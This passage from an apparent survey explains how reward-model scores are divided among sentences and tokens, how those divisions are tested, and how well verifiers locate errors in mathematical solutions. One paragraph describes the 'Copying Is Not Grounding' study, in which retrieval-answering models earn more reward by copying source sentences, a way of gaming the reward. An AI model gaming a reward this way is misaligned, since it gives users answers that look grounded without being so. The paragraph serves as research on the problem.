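In the three-sentence example, the softmax turns 1, 1 and −1 into 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so the rude remark gets a small reward. The result is worse when the total is negative. If the remark lowered the score by 4 points instead of 1, the response would score −2 and the Shapley values would be 1, 1 and −4. After the softmax, A and B would get about −1 each and the remark only −0.01, so the two sentences that raised the score would receive nearly all of the penalty.

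The researchers chose w₁ and w₂ using Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting to try. They ran 25 short training trials with 80 examples each. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each final policy won against its starting model, corrected for length.

| Reward used in training | Helpfulness data | UltraFeedback |
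|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 48.7 | 57.6 |
| Attention | 51.4 | 61.4 |
| SHAP, fixed weights | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| SHAP, optimized weights | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| SHAP and LIME, optimized | 56.3 | 64.8 |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, optimized | 51.0 | 59.6 |

Optimizing the weights helped SHAP on both datasets. Adding attention to SHAP and LIME made the results worse. A successful search would have avoided this, because it could have given attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues conclude that 25 trials may have been too few. The differences between the optimized versions are therefore weak evidence about which attribution method is best.

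### Gradients

Masking tokens one at a time takes a call for each token. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate the result from the reward model's gradient, which measures how quickly the score changes when its input changes slightly. The input for each token is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Their method, P2T, compares this with the embedding of a "null" token that should carry no content:

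share of token i ≈ (gradient of the score for token i's embedding) · (embedding of token i − embedding of the null token)

The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. One forward and one backward pass through the reward model give the estimate for every token. A negative value means the token lowers the score. The sum of the values for a sentence's tokens estimates the effect of replacing the whole sentence.

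The estimate assumes the score would keep changing at the same rate all the way to the null token. Like leave-one-out, it can also undervalue redundant sentences. If A and B give the same reason, small changes to either one may hardly affect the score, so both could get a share close to zero.

P2T uses these values to divide a process reward model's score for a step, R, among the step's tokens. It discards their signs:

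reward of token i = R + 0.5 × w_i × R, where w_i = |share of token i| / (sum of |shares| in the step)

Suppose a step scores 0.8 and has two tokens with shares of +0.3 and −0.6. Their rewards are 0.93 and 1.07, so the token that lowered the score gets the larger reward.

Surprisingly, unsigned token rewards worked better than signed ones. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.0% with rewards for final answers only, 50.6% with step rewards added, 52.6% with signed token rewards and 53.8% with unsigned ones. They suggest that signed rewards did worse because the positive and negative terms within a step don't balance. The signs may also be unreliable, since the researchers describe the estimates as potentially noisy. In either case, the better training results don't imply that unsigned rewards divide the score more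 accurately.

### Bargaining between sentences

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the score among sentences first and then among the tokens in each sentence. For every sentence, the method creates up to three versions with one word deleted and records how the score and the sentence's embedding change. It uses these changes to estimate an influence vector v_i, which points in the direction that raises the score.

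The next step borrows from Nash bargaining, a theory of how parties should divide a joint gain. The method gives each sentence a positive weight β_i and adjusts the weights until, for every sentence,

u_i = v_i · (sum over all sentences j of β_j × v_j), and u_i × β_i = 1

The value u_i is high when a sentence's influence is strong and points the same way as the combined influence of all the sentences. The sentence's share is then

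share of sentence i = u_i / (sum over all sentences j of u_j) × r(response)

If any u_i is zero or negative, the method replaces it with a tiny positive number. The fraction in front of r(response) is therefore always positive, so every share has the same sign as the total score. If the response scores +1, for example, even a sentence whose removal would raise the score gets a positive share.

A harmful sentence can still get a large share. Suppose three influence vectors are at right angles to one another and have lengths of 1, 1 and 2. The bargaining rule then makes each u_i equal to the vector's length, so a total score of 1 splits into 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. These shares would stay the same if the third vector were reversed, so that the words in its sentence lowered the score as much as they used to raise it.

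In training, Chen and colleagues apply these proportions to the difference between the response's score and a baseline. If the score is below the baseline, every sentence gets a negative update, even if the score is positive.

The method takes about 1 + 3N reward-model calls for N sentences. A training step took 21.2 seconds on the researchers' hardware, compared with 11.7 seconds for ordinary training, 13.2 for attention-based credit and 27.0 for SCAR.

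In tests with a 2-billion-parameter policy, GPT-4o-mini preferred responses from S2T-RLHF in 58.1% of comparisons and responses from ordinary training in 28.4%. The margin was smaller against attention-based credit, at 50.9% to 31.8%, and against SCAR, at 45.6% to 35.3%. Results were similar with a 4-billion-parameter policy from another model family. But the bargaining may contribute little to response quality. In a separate test against ordinary training, S2T-RLHF won 53.3% of comparisons with bargaining and 51.4% when every sentence got an equal share of the score.

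### Sentences or smaller units

Like Qiu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues consider single tokens too small to judge. They argue that sentences are a better unit for preference scores because people judge whether a claim is correct, an instruction was followed, or the tone is appropriate. Preference scores are also noisy and cover whole responses, so dividing them among tokens could turn random variation into strong signals about particular words.

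Their experiments give this argument some support. Late in training, a version that adjusted only token rewards had moved further from the starting policy than one that adjusted only sentence rewards. In an illustrative run with a high learning rate, the average reward under attention-based credit and SCAR fell below zero for much of training, while S2T-RLHF's didn't. The researchers also report smaller fluctuations in the training objective with sentence rewards, but the spread of those measurements is many times larger than the differences.

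The same paper has evidence for using units smaller than a sentence. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method, which also divides rewards within sentences, beat the sentence-only version 54.5% to 35.4%. In Wu, Tan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, dividing rewards within steps improved the result by 3.2 percentage points over step rewards alone.

The case for smaller units is clearest when one symbol decides the result. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database query that is correct except for using "at least" where it needs "more than". Penalizing the whole query would also discourage the correct table and column names. The paper's method compares the policy's predictions for each token with and without the information that the checking program uses, such as a correct query. Tokens whose predictions change most get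 the largest share of that program's reward.

On six sets of database questions, the method raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 68.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with spreading each reward evenly. It separately divides the rewards for format, for running without errors and for returning the right result. Each reward has the same sign throughout a response, but dividing them separately lets a response get credit for its format and a penalty on its wrong operator.

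These results don't contradict Chen and colleagues' concern about noise, because they studied general preferences, whereas the database rewards came from programs and the mathematics rewards came from a model trained to judge reasoning steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that sentence-level division may be a poor fit for mathematical proofs and code. A sentence is a reasonable default unit for open-ended writing but may be too large for a calculation.

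### What takes the sentence's place

Every attribution compares the response with some alternative, called the baseline. The choice can change a sentence's sign. In the pens example, the response with the wrong subtraction scored 1.9. Suppose the reward model gives these scores when something else replaces sentence 4, "Taking $4 off $24 leaves $21":

| Replacement | New score | Share of sentence 4 | Question answered |
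|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 1.6 | +0.3 | Does the response score higher with this sentence than without it? |
| Blank space (masking) | 1.3 | +0.6 | How much does the score depend on having these words here? |
| "Taking $4 off $24 leaves $20" (rewriting) | 2.4 | −0.5 | Does this sentence score higher than a correct one? |

Deletion gives the incorrect sentence a positive share of the score because the sentence fills a gap between the discount and the conclusion. Deletion is useful for deciding whether to cut the sentence, but finding out whether the policy should have written something else requires comparing it with a rewrite.

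Deletion also shortens the response, so if the reward model favors length, every sentence gets some credit just for adding words. Masking keeps the gap visible but creates text that may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Rewriting produces natural sentences but can create contradictions. Sentence 5 still says that the pens cost $21, and a reward model that detects the mismatch might score the corrected response lower than the original. Letting the policy rewrite the rest of the response would solve this, but the sentence's share would then include its effect on everything that followed.

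Cao and colleagues suggest that, ideally, the policy would fill in the missing parts many times and the reward model would score the results. The average score would show how a sentence compares with what the policy might otherwise have written. SCAR uses blank spaces instead, because sampling replacements for every combination would take much more computation.

In *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Zhang (2025) argues that earlier methods often gave inaccurate rewards because they scored partial responses, which lie outside the reward model's training data. Zhang, who also worked on SCAR, presents it as a solution because it divides the score of a complete response. But SCAR still has to score incomplete texts to calculate the shares, and Cao and colleagues list among SCAR's limitations its assumption that a reward model can score such texts meaningfully.

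S2T-RLHF's single-word deletions stay closer to ordinary text, but they test how sensitive the score is to a sentence's wording, not whether the sentence should be there. They can also miss the part that matters, because the method deletes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs when the necessary language software is available. In sentence 4, it could delete "Taking" or "leaves" but not the wrong figure.

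Even a supposedly empty token can carry meaning. Wu, Tan and colleagues trained policies with four different null tokens. Average accuracy was 53.8% with the padding token that fills unused space, 52.5% with the average of all token embeddings, 51.4% with an embedding of zeros and 50.3% with the marker that ends a response. The last result is slightly below the 50.6% from step rewards alone, so a poor baseline removed the entire benefit of dividing the reward. The researchers attribute this to the end marker signalling a finished response, which affects the reward model's judgement, so inserting it adds information instead of removing it.

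## How can one check that such a division is right?

A "right" division can mean that the shares describe the reward model correctly, or that the sentences with high shares are good. These claims need separate evidence. The imagined reward model in the pens example gives higher scores to firm conclusions, so +0.7 is an accurate share for "So the pens cost $21" even though that sentence is false.

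*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a real case. It studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents and earn a reward for sentences the documents support:

R = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

Here ρ is the proportion of sentences copied from the documents, s_c is the proportion of copied sentences that a checking model accepts, and s_a is the same proportion for sentences the answering model wrote itself. Suppose the checking model accepts 95% of copied sentences and 70% of the others. An answer that copies a fifth of its sentences earns a reward of 0.75, and one that copies four fifths earns 0.90. In the paper's experiments, answers that copied more did earn more than other answers to the same question. Giving copied sentences high credit would describe this reward correctly, although the paper treats copying as a way of gaming it.

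Chen and colleagues acknowledge that S2T-RLHF has the same limit, since dividing a score can't correct a reward model that prefers bad responses. Most available checks test only whether the shares accurately describe the reward model's scoring.

### Adding up the shares

The easiest check is whether the shares add up to the score. Shapley values always add up, and S2T-RLHF rescales its shares so that they do too. The check can therefore expose a programming error or a poor approximation, but passing it is weak evidence that the right sentences got the credit.

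Checking that the shares add up to the response's score does not show whether the division is right. In the earlier example, sentences A and B give the same reason, C is a rude remark, and the response scores 1. Shares of 1, 1 and −1 add up to the score, but so do shares of −1, 1 and 1, which credit the rude remark. Leave-one-out shares do not add up to the score, even though each is exactly the change in score that its sentence makes when all the others are present.

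### Removing the top-ranked sentences

If the shares are accurate, removing the sentences with the highest shares should lower the score more than removing others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use a test of this kind, the top-k drop, to find which parts of an input led a language model to write its response. They remove the k highest-ranked parts and measure how far the log-probability of the response falls. The equivalent for a reward model is

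top-k drop = r(full response) − r(response without its k highest-ranked sentences)

The drop should be compared with a baseline, because removing almost any text can have some effect. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports a test of three attribution methods in which removing the three parts each method ranked highest caused drops of 0.917, 0.879 and 0.802, while removing parts chosen at random caused a drop of 0.107. The difference shows that all three methods had found parts that mattered.

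Passing this test shows only that the top of the ranking is about right. In the three-sentence example, Shapley values and leave-one-out both rank A and B above C. Removing A and B lowers the score from 1 to −1, so both methods get the same result, a drop of 2, although they disagree about whether A and B deserve any credit. Removing only A or only B doesn't change the score, because the other sentence still gives the reason, so the two methods again get the same result.

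A tester can also remove the lowest-ranked sentences and see whether the score rises. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) reports tests that removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked inputs to a model that predicts deaths from health data. Attention-based credit and S2T-RLHF could rank a harmful sentence last, but they give every sentence a positive share when the total is positive, so they can't predict that removing one will raise the score.

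The same experiment shows that removal tests can favor some attributions over others. When the researchers compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, his age and sex explained much of his predicted risk. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered and physical activity mattered much more. They then tested attributions for older men by replacing features with the average values for that group. Attributions based on comparisons with similar people did much better than those based on comparisons with the general population.

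In the pens example, deleting the wrong subtraction gave it a share of +0.3, while comparing it with a correct sentence gave it −0.5. A test that deletes sentences would likewise support the +0.3 and count against the −0.5.

### Predicting the effect of random removals

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the shares together. As *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) explains, the top-k drop checks whether the highest-ranked parts matter most, while the LDS checks whether the shares predict the relative effects of different removals. For a reward model, the tester keeps many random sets of sentences, S₁ to S_m, and calculates

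predicted score of a set = sum of the shares of the sentences in it

LDS = Spearman correlation between the predicted scores and the actual scores r(S₁), …, r(S_m)

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they have the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The three-sentence example is small enough to try every set:

| Sentences kept | Actual score | Shapley | Leave-one-out | Even split |
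|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.33 |
| A, B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.67 |
| B, C | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.67 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **LDS** | | **0.87** | **0.57** | **0.18** |

The LDS distinguishes Shapley values from leave-one-out, which the top-k drop couldn't do. Even Shapley values have an LDS below 1, because fixed shares for A and B can't represent the fact that either sentence alone is enough. A low LDS can therefore mean that the shares are wrong or that the reward model's score isn't a sum of separate sentence contributions.

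The LDS uses only rankings, so doubling every Shapley value would leave it at 0.87, but checking the sum would catch that error. The tester should also use new removals, because methods such as SHAP and LIME fit their shares to a set of masked texts and would look more accurate than they are if tested on those same texts.

The size of the units affects the result. *ContextCite* (2024), which attributes a language model's response to parts of its input, got lower LDS values with words than with sentences. One explanation it offers is that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do, so adding up separate shares works less well. This is an argument for dividing a score among sentences rather than words.

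Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the LDS to test attention weights. Averaging the weights over all of a model's attention heads predicted the effects of removals poorly for one of the language models they tested. When they instead learned a separate coefficient for each head, from 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, the predictions were about as good as those of methods that need many removals for every new example. Attention-based credit also averages over heads, though only in the last layer of a reward model, so it may have the same weakness.

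### Why edited text weakens removal tests

Reward models learn mostly from complete responses, so their scores for texts with missing sentences may be unreliable. The score may fall after a removal because the missing sentences had raised it, or because the remaining text is broken and unlike those the model learned from.

Testing a sentence by removing it can make it look important just because later sentences refer to it. Comparing the result with random removals corrects for the average damage from removing a sentence, but not for the extra damage from removing that particular one.

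The test can also be circular. If the tester replaces sentences with blank spaces, as SCAR does to calculate its shares, a high LDS shows that the shares summarize how the reward model scores texts with gaps, but doesn't show how the model weighs the same sentences in an intact response. The evidence is stronger if the same sentences rank as most important whether the tester deletes them, blanks them out or replaces them with fluent text.

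### Planting a known error

Another test is to make one sentence of a correct response false and see which shares change. If the score falls from 3 to 2, the altered sentence should lose most of that point, although a later sentence that now contradicts it may also lose some. If the score doesn't fall, the reward model didn't detect the error, and even an accurate division needn't show a loss. The tester therefore has to check the total score before concluding that the division is wrong.

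A tester can create a check with a known answer by changing the scoring rule instead of the response. Suppose a program subtracts 1 point from the score of any text that contains a certain phrase, and only one sentence in the response contains it. Shapley values add up across scoring rules, so that sentence's share must fall by exactly 1 and the other shares must stay the same. Any other result means there is an error in the calculation. Passing this test is weaker evidence that the calculation is right, because a one-phrase rule is much simpler than what a reward model learns.

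### Rewriting a response along one attribute

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (ICLR 2025), Jiang, Bewley and colleagues avoid broken text by having GPT-4o rewrite responses. They take two responses to the same prompt and note which one the reward model prefers. For each of 15 attributes, such as correctness, clarity and harmlessness, GPT-4o finds the relevant words and, mainly by changing them, makes the preferred response worse on that attribute or the other response better. They then score the new version with the reward model to see whether the preference flips.

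In one example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam, and the reward model prefers the advice to "revise bonding types and practise with a friend" over another answer. The model still prefers a vaguer version of the advice, but it prefers the other answer to a version that recommends copying from a friend. This suggests that harmlessness mattered more to the preference than helpfulness.

The researchers tested three reward models and compared their rewrites with random changes by GPT-4o and edits by an older model, Polyjuice. On prompts about harmful topics, their method could flip the preference by changing either response in 69% of comparisons, against 22% for random changes and 26% for Polyjuice. For much longer responses, the figure was 33%, against 4% for random changes. Much of the advantage comes from designing each rewrite to reverse the original preference, which the other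 two methods didn't do.

One result can serve as a check because the expected answer is known. Only one of the three reward models was trained on the harmlessness dataset. On that dataset, making the preferred response more harmful was among the changes that most often flipped this model's preference, and its pattern of flips differed clearly from the other two models' patterns.

The rewrites also revealed flaws in that model. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, the model correctly preferred a response that avoided answering, but adding disrespectful language or false information to that response raised its score.

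Flip rates also depend on how close the original scores were. A rewrite that lowers the preferred explanation's score by 0.5 flips a preference with a margin of 0.3 but not one with a margin of 0.8. Changing one attribute may also change others, and the method doesn't divide the score among sentences. But a tester could apply the method to one sentence at a time and compare each change in score with the share of the score attributed to that sentence, as long as the attribution also measures each sentence against a rewrite.

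### Human marks, paraphrases and new boundaries

Comparing each sentence's share of the score with human marks is the most direct way to test whether the credited sentences are good. Agreement supports training a policy on the shares. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the attribution may be wrong, the reward model may apply a different standard from the raters, or the raters may disagree with each other, as they often did in REVEAL.

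A reward model may score steps mainly on whether they fit together, in which case a false sentence can get a large share of the credit by being consistent with the sentences around it. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question changed a reward model's ranking of solutions less than removing the first half of the steps did.

At least one method of dividing a score has been tested against human annotations. In Nikulkov's comparison on ProcessBench, attention-based credit was poor at finding errors, but that result doesn't show whether the shares of the score it assigns misrepresent how the reward model produced that score.

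Paraphrasing tests whether the shares depend on wording. If a new wording leaves the total score unchanged but moves much of the credit to another sentence, the shares aren't a reliable guide to content. Koo and colleagues treat SHAP and LIME values as uncertain estimates because these methods are sensitive to noise, so a tester should first repeat the calculation on the same text to see how much the shares vary without a paraphrase. Stable shares can still be wrong, since an even split would stay the same under any paraphrase that kept the score and the number of sentences the same.

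Changing the sentence boundaries can change how credit is divided, even when the calculation is exact. If three sentences share 2 points equally for giving the same reason, joining two of them with a semicolon lowers that pair's total from 1.33 to 1. A conclusion such as "the last sentence did the most damage" is more convincing if it holds under several reasonable ways of splitting the text.

### Intervening inside the reward model

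Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library released in April, tests a different kind of attribution. It divides the score among a reward model's internal components instead of the sentences of a response. The model multiplies its final internal state by a fixed vector w and adds a constant b. That state is the sum of what the components have written to it, so the score splits exactly:

r = w · (input embedding) + sum over all components of w · (component's output) + b

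Nadaf compared these shares with the effects of activation patching, which replaces one component's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected response and measures the change in score. Both reward models had 64 components, which Nadaf ranked once by the size of their share and once by the size of their patching effect. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the two rankings.

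| Type of response pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The attributions didn't predict the effects of the interventions. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the largest share, 5.60 points, belonged to a component in the last layer, but the largest patching effect, 30.31 points, came from one in the first layer. According to Nadaf, this is because later layers depend on what the early ones produce, while other paths can compensate for changes to a late component. The shares measure only what each component adds directly to the final state, not these indirect effects.

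Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, because patching all 64 components takes about half an hour. The results show that shares can add up exactly and still fail to predict what happens when someone intervenes. They don't show that sentence shares are wrong, and the library doesn't yet divide scores among reasoning steps. The finding is most relevant to attention-based credit, which is also calculated from the model's internals without testing any changes. Leave-one-out and Shapley values at least start from changes to the text.

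### Which checks the published methods have faced

The main experiments on SCAR, S2T-RLHF and Koo and colleagues' method mostly test how well the shares train a policy. For SCAR, Cao and colleagues report rewards, comparisons by other language models and one worked example, the film review. Koo and colleagues report rewards and benchmark results. For S2T-RLHF, Chen and colleagues also measure training stability and try simpler ways of dividing the score. The shares in SCAR and S2T-RLHF add up to the full score by design, but none of the main experiments on the three methods includes a top-k drop, an LDS, a planted error, a comparison with human marks on sentences or a paraphrase test.

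Training results are a poor way to check a division because very different divisions can produce similar policies. Chen and colleagues' policy won between 51% and 54% of comparisons against ordinary training whether the sentence shares were set by bargaining, equally or in proportion to sentence length. When these divisions differ substantially, at most one of them can describe the reward model well, but the win rates barely distinguish them.

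A removal test would add little computation to these methods. Testing a ten-sentence response on 32 random removals takes 32 extra calls to the reward model, while SCAR already makes on the order of 100 calls to calculate the shares.

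## How reliably do models find the sentence that is wrong?

Researchers can use sentence scores to find the mistake in an explanation. They can test how well this works on solutions in which experts have already marked the errors. The model being tested, called a verifier, can be a PRM or a general language model that writes out its own check.

### Two tasks and a balanced score

In the step-labeling task, the verifier marks every step as correct or wrong. In the first-error task, it identifies the earliest wrong step or indicates that there is none. For the pens example, the right answer to the first-error task is sentence 4. A verifier that picks sentence 5 gets no credit, although that sentence is false too.

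Plain accuracy is a poor measure for either task. Suppose 90 of 100 steps are correct. A verifier that approves all of them is right 90% of the time without finding a single error. One that catches 8 of the 10 errors but also objects to 12 correct steps is right only 86% of the time, though it is far more useful. Researchers therefore measure the share of correct steps that the verifier approves, a, and the share of wrong steps that it catches, b, and combine them:

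balanced accuracy = (a + b) / 2

balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

| Verifier | a | b | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Catches 8 errors, 12 false alarms | 87% | 80% | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

Balanced F1 is low whenever either share is low. The ordinary F1 score instead combines the share of errors caught with the share of the verifier's objections that are right. For the first-error task, balanced F1 is the ProcessBench F1 score from earlier sections, which is calculated over whole solutions instead of steps.

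### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of whether a model can find the first error in a solution. It uses problems from four existing mathematics sets, from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad questions. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, so the errors are ones models make on their own.

Experts also find it harder to locate an error than to approve a sound solution. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still hesitated over the harder problems, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators marked each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed. Even among the solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the first three annotators all agreed on 80%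 of the sound solutions but only 48% of the flawed ones.

Verifiers both missed errors and rejected sound solutions. On the MATH problems, one small Qwen model accepted 98% of the sound solutions but located only 3% of the errors. On the primary-school problems, a small Llama model located 43% of the errors but accepted only 8% of the sound solutions. Their balanced F1 scores were only 6.5 and 13.1. The best model in the original test was o1-mini, far ahead of GPT-4o, whose F1 averaged 61.9 across the four sets.

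### PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, tested step labeling on deliberately inserted errors. They had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular fault, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or circular reasoning. The resulting dataset has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 labeled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the solutions and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

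This method produces many examples of each fault, but they may not resemble natural mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the altered solution uses a formula for a sum where it needs a product. It also mentions the error, which solutions with natural mistakes rarely do: "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x".

PRMBench also counts redundant steps as errors, so the unnecessary remark "Such discounts are common" would count as one. PRMs averaged 50.5 on redundancy and 61.5 on false statements. The gap makes sense if they learned to judge correctness, since a redundant step can be true.

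The benchmark's score is a weighted combination of two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for faulty ones. If the weights are equal, a verifier that approves every step scores about 46, because 84% of the steps are correct, so a score in the 50s is poor. The best models scored 68.8, compared with 83.8 for three volunteers who marked 450 of the solutions between them. Some PRMs approved nearly every step. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the faulty ones.

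### Hard2Verify

By 2025, the strongest models were writing olympiad proofs, and their mistakes were harder to spot. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept 200 of them, with 1,860 steps in total. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a verifier can't just compare the last line with a known result.

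Experts spent more than 500 hours on the labels. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to mark and another 63 to review, with three rounds of review. Annotators rejected a step if it contained an error or relied on a claim that the solution hadn't properly supported. They labeled 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong.

The researchers tested 29 verifiers in October 2025. The table gives results for seven of them, in percent. The first three columns of numbers are for step labeling.

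| Verifier | Correct steps approved | Wrong steps caught | Balanced F1 | First-error balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

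The weak verifiers failed mainly by approving almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B approved a larger share of the correct steps than GPT-5 did, but it missed nine in ten of the wrong ones. Its plain accuracy would still be 61%, which hides its failure to catch wrong steps. In one case the researchers examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. A mid-sized open model accepted the step without mentioning this error.

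Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same first-error task here. The fall has no single explanation, because the problems here are more difficult, most of them have no short answer, and stronger models made the mistakes. The size of the fall is also uncertain. The researchers used 100 of the solutions to set each PRM's threshold for calling a step wrong, and the percentages imply that they computed this PRM's score on 100 solutions, of which only 18 were fully correct.

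Pandit and colleagues say such a score is well below random guessing, which they assume would score 50. That baseline suits the step-labeling task but is too high for the first-error task. A verifier that tossed a coin for each step would pass a correct nine-step solution only once in 512 attempts.

GPT-5 found it much harder to locate an error than to detect one. When it labeled every step, it found something wrong in 94% of the flawed solutions, but the published scores imply that the first step it rejected was where the error occurred in only about 68% of them. *FaithSieve* (2026), which checks proofs using formal mathematics, reports these two abilities separately for this reason. Detection is enough for a developer who only wants to discard bad solutions, but penalizing a single sentence requires locating the error.

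More reasoning raised the balanced F1 of gpt-oss-120B for step labeling from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote over up to 16 quick checks barely improved the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

### When a step builds on an error

Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier error, even if the step's own logic is sound. The instructions give the example of a solution that states 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps are marked wrong, although 3 + 5 is 8. Many school examiners instead give credit for correct work after a mistake, a practice known as "error carried forward".

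Suppose the pens explanation had a sixth sentence, "Without the discount, the pens would have cost $24." It is true and doesn't depend on the bad subtraction. Four labeling rules would treat the last three sentences differently:

| Rule | 4. $4 off $24 leaves $21 | 5. So the pens cost $21 | 6. Without the discount, $24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject steps that depend on an error (Hard2Verify) | wrong | wrong | correct |
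| Error carried forward | wrong | correct | correct |
| Mark the first error only (ProcessBench) | wrong | no label | no label |
| Reject everything after the first error | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Lee and colleagues used the last rule to turn ProcessBench's marks into a label for every step. If a verifier flags only sentence 4, that same judgement catches half of the wrong steps under Hard2Verify's rule, all of them under error carried forward and a third of them under the last rule.

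The rule has a large effect on Hard2Verify's labels. The published percentages imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contain an error, so 158 of the wrong steps are first errors and the other 622, about 80%, come later. Some of these later steps contain new mistakes, but others are probably wrong only because of what came before. The step-labeling prompt explains the rule, so a verifier that spots the first error can also get credit for rejecting the steps that follow from it. This may be one reason GPT-5 scored higher at labeling steps than at finding the first error.

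*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also distinguishes errors by severity. Its annotators record the first fatal error, which breaks the proof, and any earlier errors that a small correction would repair. They don't have to label errors after the fatal one. A verifier that stops at the first error would often be right under ProcessBench's rule, but if that error is repairable, the verifier would name the wrong step as the fatal one.

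### Newer models

The 2025 scores no longer show what the best models can do. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, August 2026) reports newer results for Hard2Verify. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 reached a step-level balanced F1 of 85.3, almost the same as GPT-5. With the paper's own prompt, which instructs the model to list specific defects, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 69.5.

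Gemini 2.5 scored 83.1 with a different prompt, so these numbers don't show that later versions are worse. A model that lists defects may name only the step where an error starts, while Hard2Verify also counts the steps that depend on that error as wrong. Opus 4.6 fits this pattern, since 82% of the steps it flagged were wrong, but it caught only 63% of all the wrong steps.

Combining several checks helped the weaker models. Wang and colleagues ran three copies of gpt-oss-120B, then had them debate their findings until they agreed. This raised balanced F1 from 69.3 for the best single copy to 82.3, at about a sixth of the cost of one check by Opus 4.6. Most of the gain came from pooling the errors that different checks had found. A majority vote did much worse because the checks often flagged different steps, so the vote discarded real errors that only one check had found.

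The researchers also tested whether locating errors helps a model correct its solutions. A jury of larger open models flagged 877 of one model's solutions to competition problems, 58% of which had the right final answer. When the model tried again with only the locations of the suspected errors, 71% of its answers were right. When it also had a description of each error and its severity, 76% were right. The researchers didn't have the model try again without feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much the locations alone contributed.

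Newer models haven't clearly improved on ProcessBench either. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 80.1 for GPT-5.5 and 84.4 for Gemini-3.8-flash, both below the 87.9 that o1-mini reached in 2024. The newer models may apply a stricter standard than the annotators and object to an earlier step, and some of the labels may be wrong, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. It seems unlikely that the newer models know less mathematics. Among PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result in a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026).

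The closest evidence for the models of late 2026 comes from a different task. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) had models check whether AI agents had met written criteria, some about the result and others about how the agent worked. With the paper's verification system, Claude Fable 5.1 had an ordinary F1 score of 0.95, wrongly counting 38 criteria as met and 40 as unmet. This is weak evidence about how these models would do on Hard2Verify, because the criteria tell the verifier what to look for, while checking a proof requires noticing errors that nobody has described.

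### Research proofs

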